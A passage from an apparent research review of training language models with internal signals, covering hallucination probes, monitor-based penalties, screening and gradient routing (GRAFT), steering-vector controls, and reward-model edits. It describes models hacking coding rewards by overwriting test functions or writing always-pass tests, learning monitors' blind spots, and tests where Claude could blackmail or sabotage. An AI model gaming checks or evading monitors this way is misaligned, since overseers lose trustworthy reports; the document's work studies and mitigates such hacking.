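The reward table has a flaw that training passed on to the student. Standing by a claim always earns zero, even if the claim is true and the probe flagged it by mistake. A correction that passes the judge's checks earns at least 0.1, and a retraction that passes them earns at least 0.065. The student therefore earns more for wrongly correcting a true claim than for standing by it, as long as the correction passes the checks.

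Before training, Gemma defended 29–44% of the true claims that the probes wrongly flagged. This fell to 3–9% after 60 steps and to at most 0.1% after 360. The rule also discouraged Gemma from defending false claims, which it had previously done 40% of the time, so the rule was reasonable when most flagged claims were false. But it gave Gemma no incentive to distinguish the true flagged claims from the false ones.

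The harm was moderate because false alarms were uncommon. In the full system, the student wrongly amended about 0.9 true claims per answer and successfully handled about 3.1 false ones. The 58% figure already includes each wrongly amended claim as a new hallucination.

Selection without training produced almost the same result. When the original Gemma wrote 32 responses and a majority vote among them chose the action, it stood by only 2–4% of wrongly flagged true claims. The figures were identical whether the probes or Gemma's ratings chose the final wording, so the vote caused the low rate. If standing by a claim is usually the minority response, sampling more responses makes it less likely to win the vote.

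About 3% of answers also failed more visibly. When asked about the court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the student first made a good correction, then retracted a later claim by writing that it knew of no such case. It kept discussing the case and repeatedly retracting what it had written. The probe scores each response separately, so the reward did not depend on how a retraction would affect the rest of the answer.

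### Whether the probes still worked

A reward signal can stop being useful even if the first round of training succeeds, so Prasad and colleagues also tested the probes on the trained student. The probe that detects hallucinations gave different results from the probes that provided the reward.

The detector worked about as well on the student as on the original Gemma. It caught 61% of the student's unsupported claims and 62% of the original's, with about 1.2 false alarms per answer in both cases. However, the detector only selected which claims the student had to respond to, and the student never earned a reward for avoiding detection.

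The reward probes were under more optimization pressure because the student trained on their scores. The researchers used the probes to choose among 32 of the student's responses, first reading the student's activations and then the frozen copy's. The success rates differed by less than one percentage point in each of the three repeats, so any changes training made to the student's activations did not stop the probes from ranking its responses.

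But the probes became less useful for selection. For the original Gemma, using them to choose among 32 responses instead of taking one raised the success rate from 17% to 31%. For the student, it raised the rate only from 52% to 55%, and using the frozen copy's activations gave almost the same result. The student may have learned to write responses of more even quality, leaving less to choose between. It may also have learned whatever the probes could already measure, so that most of the remaining differences are ones they score wrongly. The published figures fit either explanation.

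### A feature reward that did not help a robot

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) tested an internal reward on Octo-Base, a model that controls a robot arm, in the SimplerEnv simulator. Robots often get a success signal only at the end of a task, so a signal available at every moment would be valuable. An SAE trained on Octo's activations seemed to offer one, because its features varied with the task and its stage, distinguished between possible actions, and were associated with success in a small pilot.

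The researchers used this signal to choose Octo's actions, without training the model on it. They generated several candidate action chunks, each a short run of movements, and had the robot carry out the one with the highest SAE reward. This raised the SAE reward far above that of randomly chosen chunks, but it didn't help the robot complete its task.

| Method | Episodes completed |
|---|---|
| Unmodified Octo | 4 of 4 |
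| Researchers' own sampler, without reranking | 3 of 4 |
| Reranking by SAE features | 1 of 4 |
| Reranking by random features | 1 of 4 |
| Random choice of chunk | 1 of 4 |

Four episodes are too few to measure a success rate. One success in four is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 81%. Even the difference between four successes and one is weak evidence, because a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in seven if the two methods were equally good.

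Reranking by the SAE reward did no worse than choosing at random, which suggests that the reward did not steer Octo towards worse actions. The drop from four successes to one could instead come from the reranking procedure. The study could not have shown an improvement over unmodified Octo, which had already completed every episode. It does show that a feature can accompany success and be easy to increase without any visible benefit from increasing it, a pattern that Manheim and Garrabrant call causal Goodhart.

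*What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) suggests that internal signals can sometimes guide a robot. It trained simple probes on recordings of successful and failed attempts by robot models that take in images and instructions. Given two moments from the same task and time step, one probe identified which was more likely to lead to success about 92% of the time. Using this probe to choose among sampled actions raised the success rate for pushing a plate from 26.7% to 44.3%. A second task also improved, but not every task did.

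Its probes learned from actual outcomes, and the matched pairs ruled out the shortcut of recognising the task or how far it had progressed. The Octo features were not trained on outcomes, and they varied with task and stage, which the matched pairs had controlled for in the probes. The robots and tasks also differed, so this comparison can only suggest why one signal helped and the other did not.

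### The dispute over training on internal signals

Many AI safety researchers object to using interpretability tools in training at all. They expect that a model penalised for a thought the probe detects would learn to represent it in a form the probe misses, so the model would keep the thought and the developer could no longer detect it with the probe. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* reports that many in the field consider this use of interpretability "the most forbidden technique", and mentions recent criticism of Goodfire for investing in it.

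Goodfire's February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* accepts part of the objection, agreeing that a model will learn to fool a probe if training backpropagates through it, which means calculating how to change each weight to lower the probe's reading. The essay proposes working with gradient descent instead of blocking what the model would learn from training. In the hallucination project, this meant running the reward probes on the frozen copy, so the student could affect the score only through the text it wrote, not through its hidden activations.

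Running the probes on a frozen copy prevents the student from raising its score by disguising its own activations, which is the risk that worries critics most. But the frozen copy and its probes together form a fixed function from text to a score, like an ordinary reward model. The student can still learn to write text that scores highly without being accurate, which is the more familiar problem of reward hacking.

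In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a linear probe to predict whether a model with half a billion parameters had solved an arithmetic puzzle. The probe distinguished right from wrong solutions almost perfectly, and using its score to choose the best of 16 solutions raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. Using the same probe as the reward in reinforcement learning lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points. They attribute the drop to stylistic habits that had accompanied correct solutions in the probe's training data. Freezing the probe might not have prevented this, because a frozen copy would still respond to style.

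Their study is a student course project that tried the probe as a reward only on this one small model, so it can't show how often such failures occur. But it separates selection from training more cleanly than the other studies, because it used the same probe and task for both. Yeung and Ramaswamy found that the failure disappeared when they multiplied the probe's score by the result of an exact check, so that a wrong answer earned little reward whatever its style. Goodfire had no exact check for factual claims. Its LLM judge could reject vague or unreadable responses but did not test whether they were true.

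Goodfire's experiment doesn't support its general conclusion that changing behaviour is "far easier than changing representations". The student gained nothing by changing its representations, because the reward probes ran on a copy whose activations it could not alter. To compare the two, researchers would have to run the probes on the student itself during training and see whether it changed its behaviour or its representations.

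The evidence that the signal survived is more convincing. Nearly 12 million responses were scored during training, and Gemini's grades improved as training went on. A penalty limited the student's drift from a reference model, which was the original Gemma at first and a partly trained student after step 192. The result counts against the prediction that any training on an internal signal soon ruins the signal. The prediction could still hold for longer training, for a live probe, or for a penalty on detected misbehaviour, where the model would gain directly from hiding it.

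The Octo study can't test whether a signal decays, because Octo's weights never changed. Its features failed to help on their first use, which counts against the idea that any interpretable feature will serve as a reward. Goodfire did not claim that, and the failure doesn't bear on whether a frozen copy protects a good feature.

Some researchers reject the straightforward method but support studying it. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* agrees with the AI safety writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz that it should not be used on language models. It also argues that the human brain does something similar. People find it rewarding to believe that a distant friend is happy, so some of the brain's reward must depend on activity inside its learned model of the world. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* says it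 is unclear whether the approach would do more good than harm in frontier models, but that not finding out would clearly be a mistake.

Critics also worry that using interpretability in training would mean losing it as an independent test of the finished model. Goodfire proposes training with tools that need little compute, such as SAEs, and reserving slower ones, such as activation oracles, for testing. It concedes that both kinds of tool may rest on the same assumptions about how models represent information, which would make the tests less independent. The tools may also be trained on the same labels. An activation oracle trained on Gemini's verdicts, as Goodfire's probes were, would tend to miss the same false claims, even if it reads the activations differently.

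## Monitors used as penalties or filters in training

Goodfire used hallucination probes to reward a model for good responses. A monitor can instead flag bad responses so that training treats them differently. Realistic monitors miss some bad responses, and what the model learns from the ones they miss depends on how the developer uses the flags.

### What happens to a missed hack

The simplest use of a flag is to subtract a penalty from the response's reward. Screening drops the flagged response from the update, so the model learns nothing from it. Gradient routing lets the model learn from the flagged response but confines the changes to added parameters, which the developer deletes after training.

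The main studies of these methods use GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that, like Goodfire's training, compares each response with its group's average.

Suppose a coding model earns 3.5 points for code that passes the tests and 0.5 for code that fails. It writes eight responses to one problem: an honest solution, three honest failures, and four hacks that pass the tests. The monitor catches three of the four hacks, and the penalty is 3 points. The table shows how far each kind of response scores above or below the average of the responses used for comparison.

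| Treatment | Honest solution | Flagged hack | Missed hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.13 | +1.13 | +1.13 |
| Penalty | +2.25 | −0.75 | +2.25 |
| Screening | +1.80 | No effect | +1.80 |
| Gradient routing | +1.80 | +1.80, in the removable parameters only | +1.80 |

All the treatments reinforce the missed hack exactly as much as the honest solution, because the training procedure can't tell them apart. The penalty reinforces it twice as strongly as no treatment does, since taking points from the flagged hacks lowers the average. (GRPO also divides these numbers by the spread of rewards in the group, which changes their size but not their sign.)

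Under a penalty, a missed hack earns 3 points more than a flagged one, so training favours missed hacks. Screening also favours them, because it never reinforces flagged ones. With gradient routing, both kinds earn the same reward, so switching from one to the other doesn't increase reward. But a missed hack still changes the parameters that the developer keeps. Routing therefore works only if missed hacks stay rare, or if most of what the model learns from them ends up in the removable parameters.

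### Penalties and screening on a coding benchmark

*Steering RL Training* compared penalties with screening on Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, using medium and hard programming problems. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests would check the code. The model could replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name. Before training, it hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of responses. Without a monitor, the model discovered the loophole within about 100 steps in every run, and the trained models hacked in 79% of responses. In another 14%, they solved the problem but still replaced the tests.

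The researchers tried five monitors, with three runs for each combination of monitor and treatment. The ground-truth monitor ran the real tests, and two weakened versions had some labels flipped at random to lower their accuracy to 90% and 70%. The others were a linear probe trained on hacks of the same kind and an LLM judge, Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Monitor | Hacking with a penalty | Hacking with screening | Effect on coding |
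|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | About 0% | 0.9% | Better than training without the loophole |
| Probe | 0% | One of three runs hacked | Less damage than with the judge |
| LLM judge | No run above 20% | Two of three runs hacked | Clear loss of performance |

Most runs ended with either almost no hacking or a hacking rate of 40–60%, so an average over three runs is not very informative. Across all five monitors, hacking exceeded 20% in four of the 15 screening runs and one of the 15 penalty runs.

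Coding performance correlated more strongly with the monitor's accuracy under screening (0.83) than under penalties (0.75). At equal monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems. Under screening, a false alarm only wastes an honest response, but under a penalty it also makes the model less likely to write similar ones.

The only penalty run in which hacking broke out used the 90% accurate monitor, because hacking still earned more on average than failing honestly on problems the model couldn't solve. A hack earned 0.5 points when the monitor caught it and 3.5 when it didn't, for an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, while an honest failure earned 0.5. Raising the penalty from 3 points to 4 would have lowered the average for hacking to −0.1, but it would also have taken more points from honest responses flagged by mistake.

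The same arithmetic gives a break-even point. If the model solves a share s of the problems and the monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3s − 0.3 on average. This equals 0.8 when s is 20%, about how often Qwen3-4B solved the training problems at the start.

### Less favourable results from ten runs

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a workshop paper on the benchmark, reported that the best treatments matched training without a loophole and did not significantly increase hacking. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) got less encouraging results in a larger follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, which trained each condition ten times and for twice as many steps. Their standard probe was built from unrelated examples of deception, and their standard judge was Qwen3 235B. With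 either as a penalty, most runs still ended in hacking. Models trained with the judge solved 12.7% of test problems, barely more than before training, and those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer than before.

The earlier success with a probe may have depended on training it on the right kind of hack. Wong and colleagues found that a probe trained on hacks from the benchmark itself suppressed hacking again, but they tested it on an easier mix of problems, which reduces hacking even without a monitor. On problems that the model initially solved 49% of the time, 60% of unmonitored runs hacked, compared with all of them on the standard set.

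Ground-truth monitors weakened with random errors to 90% or 70% accuracy matched or beat the real probe and judge, even when the real ones were more accurate. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the random errors having no pattern for the model to learn. Their explanation fits the earlier distinction between noise and consistent error.

But overall accuracy doesn't show how many hacks a monitor misses. On a set of test responses, the judge was 86% accurate but missed a third of the hacks, and the probe was 76% accurate but missed about half. A monitor that is wrong at random 10% of the time misses only a tenth. The random monitor with 70% accuracy is a fairer match for the judge because it misses 30% of hacks, but it also flags 30% of honest responses, compared with the judge's 3.5%. Randomness is a plausible reason for the difference, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because monitors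 that flagged more responses generally suppressed hacking better in the same study.

Screening with the ground-truth monitor failed in four of the ten runs, even though the monitor caught every hack. A response counted as a hack only if it replaced the tests and got the problem wrong. Responses that replaced the tests but solved the problem counted as honest and earned full reward, so the model learned to replace tests and then began to hack. A more accurate monitor using the same definition would not have fixed this, because the definition itself was flawed.

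Stronger penalties suppressed hacking better, but when the researchers doubled the penalty and made it grow with the monitor's score, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only incorrect answers. Very light penalties had little effect.

Wong and colleagues combined their lessons and tested them in two other settings. They lowered the monitors' thresholds to flag more responses, added easier problems, and used a more capable judge. They also used probes for screening instead of penalties. In a medical chat task that gave partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess, the original probe penalty did not reduce hacking. The revised version cut hacking by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of training without the loophole, and lowered performance by 1.2 points.

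The other task rewarded biographies too heavily for detail, so the model invented facts. The revised judge cut this by 86.2 points, but the revised probe cut it by only 9. No treatment in the study completely prevented hacking without reducing performance.

### Signs of the monitors' blind spots

In *Steering RL Training*, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from start to end in runs where the model hacked, and changed much less in the others. The judge made more mistakes on long responses, and in one run where the model hacked, responses grew unusually long while the judge's accuracy fell. The model seems to have inherited the judge's blind spot, but there were too few such runs to be sure. Screening can also fail when the monitor discards too many responses. In one probe run, it came to discard more than half, so the few hacks it missed dominated the updates.

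The follow-up supports the inheritance explanation more strongly. The biography probe caught 68% of hacks in a test before training, but only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during training. In three of the coding runs, the judge's accuracy on hacks fell by 43%. Wong and colleagues tested three judges not used in training on the same responses, and those judges' accuracy fell by 30–34%, so a second judge would have missed many of the same hacks.

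A held-out monitor of a different kind may do better. *hacktrace* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a penalty from a monitor based on word frequencies. The penalty worked at first, but by step 240 cheating had returned and appeared in 46% of the responses that passed the visible tests. A different monitor, not used in that training, flagged 96% of the cheating responses. In longer runs with this second monitor as the penalty, cheating fell to zero at one penalty strength, but at half that strength the monitor did worse than a rival monitor.

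Models trained against an internal monitor have sometimes learned to satisfy it without behaving better. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) found that this depended heavily on where the penalty was applied. Using monitor scores as a penalty in the reward kept hacking near zero in all six runs, but putting the penalty directly into the training loss eventually failed in ten of twelve runs.

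### Routing flagged responses into removable parameters

Ward and colleagues designed GRAFT, published in October 2026, to use a flawed monitor without making it part of the reward. They freeze the original model and add two small sets of neurons, the retain adapter and the forget adapter, to every layer. Both are active while the model learns the task. Responses that the monitor flags update only the forget adapter, at double strength, and all other responses update both adapters. Without the doubling, the model would learn flagged behaviour more slowly than other behaviour, and the monitor would again act as a hidden penalty.

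The researchers delete the forget adapter after training. The finished model has to work without it, so a small part of training runs with it switched off, normally on separate tasks that offer no opportunity to hack.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B solved number puzzles, such as combining 44, 19 and 35 to make 98. It returned its solution and the test in separate files, and earned full reward if the solution passed the returned test. It could cheat by writing a test that always passes, deleting the rule that the solution must use each number once, or substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor detected every always-pass test and nothing else.

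| Training | Responses that hacked |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7% |
| Penalty on flagged responses | About 26% |
| Two adapters without routing, one deleted | About 22% |
| GRAFT | 1.6% |

The penalty eliminated always-pass tests, but the model deleted the rule in about 26% of responses, up from 1.6% before training. This is an inherited flaw in the strict sense, and the researchers could measure it because they had chosen the blind spot themselves. They also ranked the models trained without GRAFT the way a developer might, by reward minus twice the rate of detected hacks. The top-ranked model was trained with a penalty and hacked in 28% of its responses.

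The model also learned the task with GRAFT. Ward and colleagues give the increase in puzzles solved over the starting model as roughly 16 percentage points in their main discussion and 19 in their detailed results.

However, the model never developed a habit of deleting rules, so there was none for deleting the forget adapter to remove. Always-pass tests earned full reward throughout training, so other hacks offered little extra reward. With the adapter still in place, the model used always-pass tests in up to 38% of responses.

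Toy tasks provide a better test of whether GRAFT can remove hacks that the monitor misses, because in some the model used such hacks throughout training. The researchers trained a model with 135 million parameters on six tasks, including the one where the monitor overlooked "indeed". Penalties and screening nearly eliminated the detectable hacks but left high rates of undetectable ones. GRAFT reduced both kinds and had the lowest overall hacking of the methods tested. The monitor still had a limited role in GRAFT's reward, because updates with the forget adapter switched off included a penalty for flagged responses.

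Ward and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why missed hacks are removed. The forget adapter may already make those hacks likely, which leaves the retain adapter less to learn from them. Or the forget adapter may take up most of each update because it already contains something useful for hacking. They found only limited evidence for either.

They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate recorded coding sessions, half of which contained hacks, and labelled only a fifth of those hacks. When prompted to cheat, the GRAFT version did so on none of 99 tasks. A version trained on data with every hack removed cheated on about 30%, the same as the untrained model. Without that prompt, most of the methods tested, including GRAFT without routing, had hack rates below about 5%, so the experiment shows little about GRAFT's benefit in ordinary use. Each method had only one training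 run.

### Where GRAFT fails

GRAFT depends on the hacks the monitor misses resembling the ones it flags closely enough for the forget adapter to cover both. In a toy addition task that rewarded filler words, the GRAFT model's hack rate rose to about 60% when the researchers swapped the words that the monitor could and couldn't detect.

GRAFT can also leave the model worse at its task. Unflagged honest responses update both adapters, so deleting the forget adapter may delete useful skills. In a sorting task, the model came to attempt the hack on every prompt, so GRAFT had no honest answers to reinforce and could not teach it to sort. A penalty did slightly better. When the monitor caught as few as 10% of the detectable hacks, GRAFT still led to less hacking than a penalty but often solved fewer problems.

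The experiments also favoured GRAFT by design, because Ward and colleagues chose tasks and monitors for which penalties fail. Their results therefore can't show how often penalties fail in practice. The reinforcement-learning experiments used models of at most eight billion parameters and simple rule-based monitors with fixed blind spots. An LLM judge's mistakes are less regular, and the forget adapter might not generalise across them. In a variant of the number puzzle where only half the prompts allowed hacking, GRAFT did no better than inoculation prompting, which invites the model to hack during training and removes the invitation afterwards.

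### Steering vectors in place of a monitor

GRAFT needs a monitor to decide which responses to route. A separate experiment on the Qwen3-4B coding benchmark tried using a steering vector for this. The vector was the difference in means between cheating and honest solutions, computed from about 20 pairs.

At first, routing by the vector reduced hacking from 32.3% to zero, but so did routing by a vector for vampires versus werewolves. To save time, the experimenter had inserted ready-made hacks into the early training batches, while the honest solutions all came from the model itself. Almost any meaningful direction could therefore separate the inserted text from the model's own.

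When all the responses came from the model, the vectors were poor classifiers. The experimenter scored them from 0 to 1, counting false alarms more heavily than misses. False alarms seemed more harmful because they would send what the model learns from honest solutions into the adapter due for deletion, though the experimenter knew of no study that had tested this. The best vector built without labels from the training run scored 0.45, and the vampire vector scored as high as 0.37. The 0.45 may overstate that vector's accuracy, because the experimenter tried several kinds of example pair and kept the best. A direction fitted to the true labels reached only 0.69, which suggests that a single direction could not separate hacks from honest solutions precisely, however good the examples.

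The experimenter then dropped the classifier and used the contrast between cheating and honest solutions only to set the adapters' starting values. The two adapters started with opposite signs along this contrast, so that one would learn to hack more easily. Every response updated both adapters. With both active, the trained model hacked 52.9% of the time. Resetting the adapter on the hacking side reduced that rate to 19.5%, and the model solved 17.2% of problems.

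A control run reversed the signs, which should have put more of the hacking into the adapter that remained. After the reset, this model hacked 22% of the time and solved 15% of problems. The final hack rate with the correct signs was only about 2.5 percentage points lower, and the evaluations used 32 prompts. Much of the 63% reduction may have come from discarding half of what the model had learned, regardless of the vector's direction.

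## Checks that separate a real effect from an inherited one

Reversing the adapters' signs was an easy control to run, but it changed what a 63% reduction in hacking seemed to show. A steering study that selects one of many candidates needs several such checks, because one check can miss an error that another detects.

### A protocol for choosing a vector

Suppose a researcher wants to make a model more honest and has 50 candidate vectors and an LLM judge. Four steps would expose most of the errors described so far.

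| Step | Error it detects | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Use separate prompts to build, choose and test | A score inflated by luck | Anything the judge wrongly rewards on every prompt |
| Rescore with a different kind of grader | Preferences peculiar to the judge or its instructions | Errors that both graders share |
| Measure an outcome without a judge | Changes in wording that leave behaviour as it was | Side effects outside the measured outcome |
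| Search equally hard among random directions | Gains that any search could have produced | A flaw that real candidates exploit better than random ones |

The researcher sets aside test prompts before building any vector, and uses them only once. Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026) did this in *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*. A task vector carries information about a task, such as labelling reviews positive or negative, into a prompt that doesn't mention the task. They split each vector into parts, searched for the best mix of the parts, and tested the result on 500 new examples per task. All 16 optimised vectors still beat the originals, but in the smaller of their two Llama models, seven of the eight gains shrank on the new examples, one of them from 6.6 percentage points to 2.4. A researcher who tries another candidate on the same test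 prompts after a disappointing result is now using those prompts to choose a vector.

A second judge helps most if its instructions differ from the first judge's. To grade honesty, it could check each factual claim against a reference and ignore tone. *ORBIT* (2026) rescored one set of steered outputs with a judge from another company, and the two judges' coherence scores correlated at 0.86. But the paper's coherence prompt includes an instruction not to assess factual correctness. If both judges followed it, their agreement can't show that the answers were true, and neither can the agreement in GRACE's cross-judge check.

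Even a sensible second score can fail to detect anything. To test for this, *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) replaced the rescored judgments with random numbers and recalculated its results. Of 3,142 figures, 1,849 didn't change, so a second grader could not have contradicted them. The second grader also needs to be checked against people. In *SteerCheck* (2026), Luo, Liang and Xuan tried an automatic grader that failed this check, with an F1 score of 0.562, and did not base firm conclusions on its scores.

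The outcome measured without a judge should be as close as possible to the behaviour that matters, as it was in Meek and colleagues' corrupted coding tests. A shift in the model's preference between two written answers is weaker evidence. Luo and colleagues found that such a shift carried over to independent data in one of two models, but improved accuracy carried over in neither. Damage should also be measured separately. Hundia and colleagues show a garbled response that scored 0 out of 2 for fluency but +3 for corrigibility, on a scale from −5 to 5.

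### Giving random directions the same chance to win

The usual control is a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) used random vectors to test whether any vector of that length would make a model decline to answer, and found that they had no clear effect. This control tests whether the vector's length alone explains the effect, but it doesn't account for the search that selected the vector.

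Suppose none of the 50 honesty candidates has any effect, so their scores differ only by luck. A single random direction is then a 51st draw, and it beats the winner only if it scores highest of all 51. A winner with no effect therefore passes the test 98% of the time.

In a matched search, the researcher tests 50 random directions with the same layers, strengths, prompts and judge as the original search, and keeps the best. If the original search's winner is no better than a random direction, it will beat the best random one only half the time. If the researcher runs 20 separate random searches, it will beat all 20 of their winners about once in 21 tries. This takes a lot of compute, because one GRACE search generates 5,000 steered answers, so 20 control searches would generate 100,000.

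Testing on new prompts doesn't remove the need for a matched search over random directions, because random directions can have real effects. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the measure of social events in a model's stories by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. The intended directions moved the measure further, by 18 to 34 points relative to the random one. But if the true effects of random directions have a standard deviation of five points, the best of 50 random directions will raise a score by about 11 points on average, and the effect will persist on new prompts.

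Horiba and colleagues compared their method with an equally large search over random directions. Their method tried 42 mixes of two meaningful parts of a task vector, one favouring all the permitted labels and the other favouring the right label. For the control, they split the same vector along two random directions and tried 42 mixes, repeating this with five random pairs. Searching the random directions also improved accuracy. The meaningful parts did clearly better for vectors built from instructions, but their advantage was smaller for vectors built from examples. If the researchers had compared the optimised vectors only with the originals, they would have credited the meaningful parts with the whole improvement.

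Directions of equal length can also disturb a model by different amounts. Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted the strength of each direction until it changed the model's predictions on neutral prompts by about the same amount. They then compared a difference-in-means vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B with 960 control directions. The vector shifted the model's preference for the honest answer by 4.23 on average.

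| Control directions | Effect exceeded by the top 5% | Controls that beat the vector | Cosine similarity of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Random within the eight main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Rebuilt after randomly swapping examples within pairs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

A single random direction would exceed 2.35, more than half of the vector's effect, only 5% of the time, but the best of 50 would exceed it about 92% of the time. The vector still had a larger effect than all 320 random directions, which is good evidence that its effect didn't come from searching alone.

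The third control can produce near-copies of the vector, although it seems the most demanding because it uses the same examples and the same calculation. Swapping the two examples in a pair only reverses the sign of their difference. If every pair had the same difference d, any average of swapped and unswapped pairs would lie along d, and rescaling it would give exactly d or −d, however many pairs were used. Real pairs are less uniform, but all four controls that beat the vector had cosine similarities with it above 0.80. The vector failed the strict test that the researchers had fixed in advance, and they kept that verdict, but the failure is hard to interpret because the controls that beat it were so similar to it.

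*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found that difference-in-means vectors produced an average gain of 0.124 on held-out data, while three kinds of control direction produced almost none. It fixed the settings before making this comparison, which limits the role of luck, but did not search for the best controls. Random edge sets have the same weakness when used as controls for a circuit found by search. Heap and colleagues avoided it by running the whole SAE procedure on their randomised models.

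A matched search cannot expose an inherited flaw if the judge that selected the intervention also scores the comparison. If that judge rewards hedging, a vector that makes the model hedge will easily beat random directions. The researcher therefore needs to score both the winning vector and the winning random directions with the held-out grader. If the random winners improved a lot on the judge's scores but not at all on the held-out grader's, that would also show how easily a search can exploit the judge.

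### Repairing the grader from the inside

Researchers have also tried to remove a grader's flaws by editing its internals. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) did this for reward models that calculate a score as r = w · h, where h is the final activation for a response and w is a fixed list of weights called the reward head.

Their benchmark has 1,203 pairs of responses. In each pair, one response is good, and the other has a flaw such as an invented legal citation. For each type of flaw they wanted to remove, the researchers took the training pairs in which the reward model preferred the flawed response. The average difference in activations gave a "hacking direction". They combined three or four such directions into a subspace and changed the reward head to

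w_new = w − αPw

where Pw is the part of w inside the subspace and α is the strength of the edit. If w = (3, 1) and the hacking direction is (1, 0), a strength of 1 gives (0, 1), so the reward model ignores that direction. A strength of 1.25 gives (−0.75, 1), so it now penalises responses that lie further along it. The chosen strengths ranged from 1.1 to 2.5 across eight reward models, so HARVE always reversed the preference instead of merely removing it.

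The researchers used 157 pairs to find the directions, 79 to choose the strength and 967 for the final test. On the types of flaw they targeted, the eight reward models preferred the good response in an average of 62% of test pairs before the edit and 86% after it. The paper's summary gives a smaller gain of 21.1 points. Fine-tuning on the same training pairs helped less.

The cleanest test of transfer comes from two categories that the researchers used only for testing. The average rate rose by 5.7 points for responses that answered the wrong question, but fell by 1.1 points for polished responses with hidden errors. The edit therefore did little for new examples in which style outweighed substance, which is one of the flaws a steering search is most likely to inherit.

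The paper also reports gains on RM-Bench, a separate benchmark, as evidence of transfer. But the researchers chose each intervention strength partly by balancing performance on the targeted flaws against performance on RM-Bench, so those results are not fully held out. The largest gain, 20.7 points, came from the model with the largest intervention strength.

The way Liu and colleagues chose training pairs also doesn't ensure that the directions represent hacking. If the reward model scores the flawed response higher, w · h is larger for that response, so the difference in activations must point partly along w. Averaging such differences therefore always gives a direction that raises the reward, even if the pairs have nothing to do with hacking. A better control than a random subspace would apply the same procedure to pairs of equally good responses, with the same choice of strengths. Liu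 and colleagues did not run either control, or test whether training with an edited reward model produces less hacking.

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) edited the activations of an LLM judge. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared its own summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's and often preferred its own. A majority vote of three other models decided whether each preference was fair. The table shows how often each method changed Llama's choice when authorship was hidden from it and when authorship was shown.

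| Method | Unfair votes for itself | Fair votes for itself | Fair votes for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Difference in means, shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Fitted vector, hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fitted vector, shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

A judge that always voted for GPT-3.5 would score 100%, 100% and 0%, and the difference-in-means vectors come close to those scores. If half of Llama's votes for itself were unfair, the "hidden" version would correct about 49 unfair votes and overturn about 44 fair ones out of every 100. Fine-tuning corrected fewer unfair votes but overturned far fewer fair ones, though its figures may overstate how well it works because the researchers trained it on all the examples.

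The 97% also depends on how the researchers chose the edit and defined an unfair vote. They fitted vectors at layers 14 to 16 because those layers did best in their evaluations, and they describe no separate set of articles for a final test. When they compared the three models' verdicts with human judgments, the two matched on 85% of the votes for Llama that the models labeled fair, but on only 44% of those labeled unfair. Since there were only two summaries to choose from, people apparently sided with Llama in most of the cases the vector was meant to correct. If so, the edit inherited a flaw from the models that supplied its labels.

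### An analogy from model training

Evidence from training applies to fixed steering vectors only by analogy, but it shows how a measure that researchers optimise can diverge from one they do not optimise.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied tests in which Claude could pursue its goal through blackmail or sabotage. They trained a Claude model on about 10,000 similar scenarios, using an LLM judge to keep only responses that avoided the misconduct. This lowered the rate of misconduct on the tests from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%, and training on a larger set of them lowered it to about 1%. But training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. The researchers warn that such training can make misalignment harder to detect without removing much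 of it.

A dataset in which Claude advised users on their own ethical dilemmas improved the test score just as much with about one twenty-eighth of the text. It also gave better results on an audit. Because the advice was not much like the tests, a good test score was stronger evidence of a general change.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for ways to train ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, out of small models. About a quarter of the methods used steering during training. For each failure, the agents tried to raise a combined score on three to five benchmarks. The score fell to zero if any benchmark failed to improve.

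The researchers also kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. Each had to test the same behaviour with different material. For prompt injection, for example, where a model obeys instructions planted in its data, the agents worked with ordinary text tasks, while the hidden benchmark gave the model tools to use. The operating system blocked the agents' access to the hidden data.

The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The researchers then used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they needed another test. They used Petri, an auditing tool, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 both write new scenarios and judge the responses. The chosen methods beat the untrained models in almost every comparison.

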